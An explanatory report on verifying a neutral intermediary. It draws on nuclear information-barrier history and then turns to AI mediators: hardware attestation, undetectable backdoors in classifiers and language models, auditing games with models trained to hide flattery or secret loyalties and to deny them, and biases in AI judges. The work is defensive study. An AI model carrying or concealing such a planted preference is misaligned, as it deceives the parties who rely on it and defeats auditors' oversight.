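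*The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010) describes the first version of the two countries' information barrier. Each country built a prototype from one joint design, with a gamma-ray detector and an electronic unit. A green light meant that the container held the declared radioactive material, and a red light meant that it held too little or none. The unit then deleted its data. The two governments considered joint design essential because a coloured light gives inspectors so little to check.

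The unit consisted of modules made from ordinary commercial parts. Before a measurement, the inspectors could ask the host to swap any module and could then examine it for alterations. After a measurement, they could examine every module except the one that had processed the data.

The partners tested both prototypes in Norway in June 2009, in an exercise that reversed their roles. Norway played Torland, a nuclear state that was dismantling a bomb, and the United Kingdom played the inspectors from Luvania. A cobalt-60 source stood in for plutonium. The inspectors used the barrier four times as the bomb came apart, and it confirmed the material each time. To detect swapped seals, they marked each seal with glitter in glue and later compared photographs of the glitter patterns.

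The exercise left out the hardest part, authenticating the equipment. The host supplied everything used in the sensitive area, and the inspectors only pretended to check it. Both teams reported high confidence that they had met their obligations, despite what the paper calls obvious weaknesses in the technology and procedures.

Even an accurate green light would have shown only that the right material was present, not that the object was the declared bomb. The partners call this the initialization problem. A buyer who enters a false limit into an intermediary creates a similar problem, however secure the intermediary is. The inspectors asked for documents about the bomb's history, but these had limited value unless measurements supported them.

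In December 2010, the United Kingdom hosted a later exercise at one of its real weapons sites. For security reasons, the host would not explain how the container was built. The Norwegian inspectors also knew too little about the building to judge whether the host could fool the detector, and they never arrived at a suitable inspection plan.

The partners then adapted the barrier to plutonium. According to Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), it determined whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 exceeded an agreed threshold, without disclosing the ratio. They tested it on plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012, improved the analysis, and tested it again on standard samples in 2014. They also wrote the software in both the language Ada and assembly code, which is much closer to the processor's instructions, to see whether one was easier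 to authenticate. The partners published the algorithm, and *Investigating the method of UK-Norway initiative Information Barrier* (Reistad, Syed and colleagues, 2019) analysed how robust and sensitive it was. Reistad's institute had taken part in the project, so the analysis was not fully independent.

The 2015 paper distinguishes trust in a partner from confidence that cheating would be detected. A state can have either without the other. The partners concluded that verification must produce high confidence whatever the level of trust, and warned that people who get on well may confuse the two. In 2009 the hosts and inspectors became friendlier as the work went on. The partners still described their barrier as a research tool that would be challenging to use in a real inspection.

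### A processor from the 1970s

*Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) reviewed three decades of information-barrier prototypes and found none that a host would allow near a classified object and whose result an inspector would also believe. It attributed this to a lack of trust in the electronics. One American system ran on Windows XP, and even the UK-Norway barrier used a modern microcontroller.

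Kütt and Glaser's own barrier runs on an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its processor, the 6502, has 4,237 transistors, while a current processor has billions. Enthusiasts have photographed the chip, reconstructed its entire circuit, and built a working replica from separate transistors. Kütt and Glaser trust the chip because its simplicity leaves very little room for a hidden switch, and because it is implausible that a manufacturer in the 1970s planted a flaw to defeat an instrument nobody had yet imagined and that the flaw has escaped notice ever since.

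The barrier compares each item with a template, which is a measurement of a reference warhead. Inspectors might choose that warhead at random from deployed missiles, which would make it hard for the host to substitute a fake and would ease the initialization problem. The barrier counts 262,144 gamma rays, sorts them into 12 energy ranges, and calculates

χ² = sum over the 12 ranges of (M − T)²/T

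M is the item's count in a range and T is the template's. If the template has 1,000 counts in one range and the item has 1,100, that range adds 10 to the score. The item passes if its total score is below a threshold both sides agreed on.

Kütt and Glaser made 150 measurements of a cobalt source that matched the template and 150 of the same source with a weak caesium source added. The scores clearly separated the two. A measurement took two to three minutes at the count rate they expect in a real inspection. The program is about 4,000 bytes long, so an inspector could read all of it.

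The argument from age applies only to the old parts, and Kütt and Glaser had to design new circuit boards to connect the detector. Factories still make the 6502, so a host could order a doctored one today. Kütt and Glaser planned to check chips against the known design with X-ray microscopy, or to confirm their age. The template is another weakness, because it contains the secret and the barrier has to store it between inspections.

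Kowitt and colleagues object that old computers still run software, which somebody has to authenticate. Their alternative, published in May 2026, has no processor or software. It consists of about 500 resistors, transistors and other simple parts, each large enough to X-ray or take apart, and only 15 of them handle the raw signal.

The device sends neutrons through the item and counts those that arrive in two short periods. Uranium-235 absorbs many of the neutrons that would arrive in the first period but few of those that would arrive in the second. The ratio of the two counts was 0.372 for highly enriched uranium and 0.482 for a depleted uranium fake, a difference of about six standard errors. The inspectors see the raw counts, so the host disguises the item's composition by placing a uranium foil of undisclosed thickness in the beam. Kowitt and colleagues acknowledge that somebody could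 still substitute a part at the factory or in transit. They tested only thin, simply shaped pieces of uranium, which are much easier to measure than a warhead.

### What an AI intermediary can borrow

Joint design is the easiest of these practices to apply to an AI intermediary. The buyer and seller can agree on the program, the system prompt and the permitted outputs, and either can veto any part. If they only need a price, they could copy Kütt and Glaser's approach, because a 6502 processor can compare limits of 900 and 300 and calculate the midpoint. They would type their limits into an old computer with no network connection, read the price and switch the computer off.

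A pass-or-fail light is also a strict output constraint. In the UK-Norway barrier, both sides fix the threshold in advance. Inspectors who could adjust it would find the plutonium ratio in a few measurements, just as a seller who can test any price finds the buyer's limit.

Random selection helps detect some hardware tampering. If the seller provides ten servers and the buyer chooses one to use and another to dismantle, a seller who solders a spying device into any of them risks exposure. Random selection helps less against an attack like TEE.fail, because the seller could extract the keys from all ten servers beforehand and remove his equipment. It can't expose a flaw in the model, because it works by finding a copy that differs from the agreed design, and every correct copy of a model has the same weights, including any that produce hidden behaviour.

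Part-by-part inspection does not carry over to large AI models. A model with eight billion parameters is about four million times the size of Kütt and Glaser's program. Another obstacle is that nobody can say what every weight in a large model does, the way an engineer can for each transistor in a 6502. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) draws a similar contrast between nuclear verification, which relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards, and interpretability research, which tries to explain the inner workings of models but does not yet produce conclusive evidence that all experts would accept.

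The argument from age partly applies to AI mediators. Two negotiators could choose a public model released before they planned to negotiate, so its developer could not have designed it to favour one of them. The model might still favour sellers in general, and it would probably be a less capable mediator than a newer one.

### Two computers instead of one trusted machine

Researchers studying how rival states could verify agreements about AI have drawn on this history, but they face an additional difficulty. Inspectors can measure how far a facility has enriched its uranium, but a permitted computation leaves no physical trace that distinguishes it from a prohibited one, according to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025). *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that most verification methods need years of research, and its list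 of projects to start early includes data centres that both sides trust.

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft by Cankaya from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that thirty years of arms-control research failed to produce mutually trusted electronics more complex than extremely minimal chips. Researchers have also shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon, a change that is nearly impossible to see even with an electron microscope. Cankaya therefore recommends largely giving up on a processor that both states trust and letting each state rely on its own.

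In this design, monitoring devices send the verifying state only hashes of the traffic in the other state's data centre. The verifying state later picks some of these hashes at random. The data centre's owner puts the matching records into an isolated room on site, where each state has its own computer. Both computers repeat the recorded work and check it against the agreed rules, and a result leaves the room only if the two computers' results match. Both states need to inspect only simple components, such as the fused glass fibres that send each of them a copy of the same signal.

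The buyer and seller could use a smaller version of this. Each would bring a computer to a guarded room, both computers would receive both limits, and a price would be released only if both computers produced the same one. If the seller rigged his computer to output 700 instead of 600, the buyer's computer would not match it. But his computer would also hold her limit of 900, so it could not leave the room until somebody had reliably wiped or destroyed its memory. He could also program it to output a wrong price whenever her limit was above 850, and infer from a mismatch that it was. Cankaya suggests that the parties agree on a maximum number of mismatches and investigate if there are more.

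For a language model, the two computers would have to produce identical text, even though different chips round their calculations differently. Cankaya cites a system, Verde, that achieves identical results across several Nvidia chips. Matching outputs would then be good evidence that neither side had tampered with the calculation. But both computers would be running the same model, so if it favoured sellers, both would produce the same unfair price.

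## Checking neutrality: hidden objectives, backdoors and bias

The buyer and the seller may want to check three separate claims about the model they have agreed to use:

- The agreed model is running.
- Nobody has planted a hidden preference in it.
- It treats both sides alike in practice.

Remote attestation shows only that the agreed model is running, provided nobody has forged the attestation. That model may still favour sellers, even if its developer planted no bias. If someone did plant a preference, the model may treat both sides alike until a particular phrase appears in its input.

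### What a developer can certify

Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL*M*, extend remote attestation to the way a developer made and tested a model, which they call property attestation. The developer carries out a step, such as training or testing, inside a TEE with a confidential graphics chip. The hardware then signs hashes of what went in and what came out. For a test, the signed statement includes

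Hash(model), Hash(tokenizer), Hash(test questions), Hash(score)

where the tokenizer is the program that splits text into tokens. A reader can then be sure that this model got this score on these questions. Other statements certify that a developer trained a model on a particular dataset, adapted an existing model, or obtained a particular reply. Readers can also chain statements together, for example to trace a contract proposal back to the data behind the model that wrote it.

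The weights and the data can stay secret because the statement contains only hashes. Two negotiators could therefore write a neutrality test together, have a developer run it on a secret model, and check the signed score.

Chantasantitam and colleagues measured the overhead on an Intel server with an Nvidia H100. Both columns are for work inside a TEE, so the difference between them comes from the extra hashing and signing.

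| Task | Without property attestation | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Training GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 401 minutes | 425 minutes |
| Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B (further training on a small dataset) | 258 minutes | 262 minutes |
| Testing Llama-3.1-8B on general knowledge | 7.8 minutes | 8.8 minutes |
| A session of 50 prompts with Llama-3.1-8B | 227 seconds | 256 seconds |
| A single-prompt inference with Llama-3.1-8B | 15 seconds | 43 seconds |

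Most of the delay in the last two rows comes from hashing 15 gigabytes of weights, which takes about as long for one prompt as for fifty.

The certified facts still need interpreting. A hash of the training data helps the buyer only if someone she trusts has examined the data and published its hash. A score covers only the questions in the test. The design also does not cover physical attacks such as TEE.fail, and it leaves training across many machines to future work.

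### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

No matter how carefully the parties write a test, it can miss a planted preference. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves this under standard cryptographic assumptions. In the paper's example, a bank hires a company to train a program that approves or rejects loans. The company can later sell applicants advice on which few digits of the requested amount to change so that the program always approves them.

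The proofs concern classifiers, which give one of two answers, written as 1 and −1. A dishonest trainer delivers a classifier h and keeps a secret key. With the key, she can turn any input x into a very similar input x′ for which

h(x′) = −h(x)

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish h from an honestly trained classifier. How much the trainer can achieve depends on what the tester is allowed to see.

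The proof covers any classifier if the tester can only submit inputs and read the answers, and it assumes that nobody can forge digital signatures. Under these conditions, the tester cannot find even one input on which the backdoored classifier and the original differ, and seeing some inputs that trigger the backdoor would not help the tester make a new one.

If the tester also has the weights and the training data, the proofs cover only two simple types of model: models trained with the random Fourier features method, and random networks with a single hidden layer. The trainer uses the agreed method and data, and tampers only with the random numbers that training starts from. The tester could detect this tampering only by solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible.

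Neither type is a language model. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the result to language models whose weights the tester can see, but only if the developer has put the finished model through a strong form of obfuscation, which hides how a program works. Two negotiators could refuse to use a model obfuscated this way.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that defenders can, under some conditions, reconstruct the trigger rule of a backdoor planted only by adding mislabelled examples to the training data. A training procedure that installs the rule from examples also learns it, so a defender who has the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same procedure to recover the rule. It follows that an attacker cannot use mislabelled examples to install a rule that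 is too hard to learn. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with the proof. But a buyer who only suspects a backdoor has no examples of letters that trigger it, and the proof does not cover attackers who write the backdoor into the weights directly or tamper with the random numbers.

Goldwasser and colleagues consider ways to disable a backdoor without finding it. The parties could verify the training, as long as they also generate its random numbers jointly or check them. Training the delivered model a little further may not help, because the signature-based backdoors can survive it. Adding random noise to each input can disrupt a trigger, but only if the user knows roughly how much the trigger changes the input. The nearest equivalent for letters might be to have another program reword them before the intermediary reads them. A trigger in the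 facts of a letter, such as an unusual delivery date, would survive the rewording.

### Auditing games

Some planted preferences have no secret trigger and show up in ordinary use, so an auditor has a better chance of finding them. Researchers study this with auditing games, in which one team trains a model to have a hidden behaviour and an auditor tries to identify it.

For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such models from Llama 3.3 70B. Each had one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery, self-promotion or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and further training had taught it not to confess. An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses each time. An investigation counted as a success if any guess was right.

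The agent succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time with ordinary conversation alone and 58.0 per cent of the time with the best tool. This tool has another model write a variety of openings, which the audited model continues as plain text instead of answering as an assistant. Marks and colleagues had used plain-text continuation in a 2025 auditing study.

Success depended heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour. When they trained the model on documents describing the behaviour, the best tool raised the success rate to between 83 and 87 per cent. When they used example conversations, the tool helped much less, and hardly at all with the models trained most strongly not to confess. A dishonest developer could choose the method that is harder to audit.

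Tools that read or alter a model's internal activations did worse than the best tools that only exchange text with it. On one group of easier models, they raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. One of them, meant to make the model more honest, lowered the overall rate from 35.5 to 22.3 per cent.

A more capable auditor might find more, since Haiku 4.5 is a small model. But every model in the benchmark had something to find, so the results do not show how often the agent would accuse an innocent one. Suppose the buyer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that somebody has planted a preference, and an audit would find it 58 per cent of the time. Even if the auditor never makes a false accusation, a clean result lowers her estimate only to about 4.5 per cent:

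(0.10 × 0.42) / (0.10 × 0.42 + 0.90) ≈ 0.045

### Bias that nobody planted

Most measurements of practical bias come from models acting as judges, not as mediators in a sale. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, used 15 appeal cases on which the human judges had disagreed. Four AI models wrote arguments for both sides, and 20 configurations of other or identical models decided who should win. In a follow-up, the researchers reversed the order of the parties and their arguments. The ranges in the table cover different settings of each model:

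| Judge | Winner changed when the order was reversed | Strongest advocate's win rate against the weakest |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (3.1 Pro for the order test) | 11 per cent | 66–73 per cent |
| GPT-5.1 | 14–17 per cent | 68–73 per cent |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16–18 per cent | 73–79 per cent |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 16–24 per cent | 83–91 per cent |
| GPT-5 nano | 31–58 per cent | 63–72 per cent |

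Only eight of the 20 configurations consistently preferred the party in one position. The others changed their verdicts in both directions, partly because their verdicts were unstable anyway. When given no arguments, GPT-5.1 gave its usual answer 89 to 93 per cent of the time.

A judge ought to respond to a better argument, so the advocates' influence is not necessarily a fault. In the machine sale, though, it could get the side with the better writer a better price for the same machine.

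Human judges have biases too. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. A sympathetic but legally irrelevant portrayal of the defendant swayed the judges but not GPT-4o.

The order of the answers affects newer models much less, at least when they compare two answers to a question. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested five models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Swapping the answers changed at most 6 verdicts in 100, beyond those that changed when the researchers repeated the question. The figure was 37 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o.

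Writing style still affected the new models' judgments. They often rejected the better answer when it had an emotional tone or an invented citation, and they also penalised padding. An angry or long-winded seller might therefore do worse than a calm one with the same facts. But the emotional versions may also have been less clear, and it is reasonable to distrust a fake citation.

The same study tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. All eight were biased by order and tone. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone lowered a typical model's accuracy from 99 to 42 per cent. Such models might otherwise suit an intermediary that may say only "yes" or "no", and they cost far less to run.

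Negotiators would have to test the exact model they plan to use, because the effect of the order in which answers are presented varies between models. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), the share of wins for the first answer differed from one half by 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro but by 0.125 for the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), which tested four models, swapping the order of two summaries reversed between 24 per cent (GPT-OSS-120b) and 53 per cent (DeepSeek-V3.1) of a model's verdicts.

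### Nationality and family resemblance

An AI intermediary may be biased by nationality if the two sides are states or foreign companies. *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) gave seven open-weight models accounts of attacks by one country on another, then the same accounts with the countries' names swapped. A separate model scored the inconsistency between the two replies on a scale from 0 to 15, across 5,600 pairs.

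Every model was less consistent about countries in conflict or tension than about fictional and uncontested ones. The difference ranged from 0.50 points for Gemma-4-31B to 2.11 for Qwen3.5-122B. Some models refused the task for only one of the two countries. In six of eight tests in *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines* (2026), every model picked out China as uncooperative more often than an unbiased baseline implied. Hale and Gratch warn that a mediator with a Western outlook could worsen disputes between cultures. Their own study of Americans could not test this.

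A mediator might also favour a letter that a copy of itself had written for one side. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every model ranked its own medical answers more favourably than outside models did, and hiding which model wrote each answer removed only about 8 per cent of this effect. One explanation is that models favour text in a familiar style.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed style from the comparison. Ten models each chose 20 ingredients for a story from the same list of 200, then rated their own and one another's choices. The models did not favour their own choices once the researchers had allowed for quality and excluded two models that gave nearly everything the same score. But labelling a selection "your own" instead of another model's raised its score by about 0.4 points out of 7, whether or not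 the label was true.

Two negotiators can reduce both risks by choosing a mediator from a company whose models neither uses, and by not telling the mediator who or what wrote each letter. They should still compare results on letters of equal quality, because *Who Judges Matters* (2026) notes that the effect of better writing can look like favouritism in a simple comparison.

### Swapping the sides

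The swaps in these studies can also serve as a check before a negotiation. In the machine sale, suppose Ben is the seller and Ann is the buyer. The testers run the model once, then make Ben the buyer and Ann the seller, keeping the limits at 300 and 900 and each person's style of writing. Call the two prices p₁ and p₂. If a fair price is 600 and the biases simply add up, then

favour towards sellers = (p₁ + p₂)/2 − 600

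favour towards Ben = (p₁ − p₂)/2

Prices of 680 and 640 would mean that the model moves the price 60 in the seller's favour and 20 in Ben's, perhaps because of his name or the way he writes. The testers should repeat both runs with the letters in the opposite order, in case the model also favours whichever letter it reads first.

They also have to separate bias from chance. Lukassen and colleagues measure how often verdicts change after a swap, then subtract how often they change when the same question is repeated. If 14 verdicts in 100 change after a swap and 10 change on repetition, only 4 count as bias. Abboud and colleagues used a stricter comparison, rewording the opening sentence without changing the countries. The rewording also made replies inconsistent, but swapping the countries added another 1.24 points.

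In the real sale, running the model with the letters in both orders and averaging the prices would cancel a simple preference for the first or second letter. It would not remove a preference for sellers, because changing the order doesn't change which letter is from the seller.

Swap tests miss some kinds of bias. A model that always sided with the attacked country would give consistent answers in the Poli-Bias test, since swapping the names does not change which role it favours. The formula for sellers avoids this problem only because 600 is a known fair price, and there is no such reference for a "fair" warranty.

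Averages can also hide bias in particular cases. *Silent Arbitration* (2026) gave models conflicting instructions from two people of equal authority. The models followed one person and dropped the other in 45 per cent of replies, and compromised in 30 per cent. Across all pairs, 52 per cent of the one-sided replies favoured the first person, but within each pair the models chose one person more often than the other. A model that looks balanced over a thousand sales might still consistently favour one side in a sale like Ben and Ann's.

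Finally, swap tests rarely detect a backdoor. If a trigger appears in one letter in a million, 10,000 random test letters have about a 1 per cent chance of including it. If only a key holder can produce the trigger, the chance is effectively zero.

### Open or closed weights

Both sides can test a model most thoroughly if its weights are open, meaning anyone can download them. They can run as many swaps as they like, hire separate auditors, and keep the exact version they approved. With a closed model, they depend on the developer for access and may lose it. Google withdrew Gemini 3 Pro before Suttle and Lillis could run their order test, so they had to use its successor.

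Open weights also let one side prepare in private. The seller could write 1,000 versions of his letter, test each against his best guess at the buyer's letter, and send the one that gets the highest price. If every statement in it is true, a filter for prompt injection would have nothing to catch. The buyer can do the same, so the side with more skill and computing power has an advantage.

Closed weights make such rehearsal harder only if the public cannot use the model through an online service. They also leave the parties more dependent on the developer's honesty. Property attestation is a compromise because the developer can keep the weights secret while proving how the model scored on tests that both sides wrote. The parties would have to limit the number of tests, since they would learn something from each result about how to write for that model.

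The two sides could also approve several open models, seal both letters, and only then draw one model at random. This might make a letter tuned to one model less effective, but a letter that sways one model may well sway the rest. Lukassen and colleagues found that the same prompts tended to change the verdicts of both typed decision models and ordinary language models, with a correlation of 0.95.
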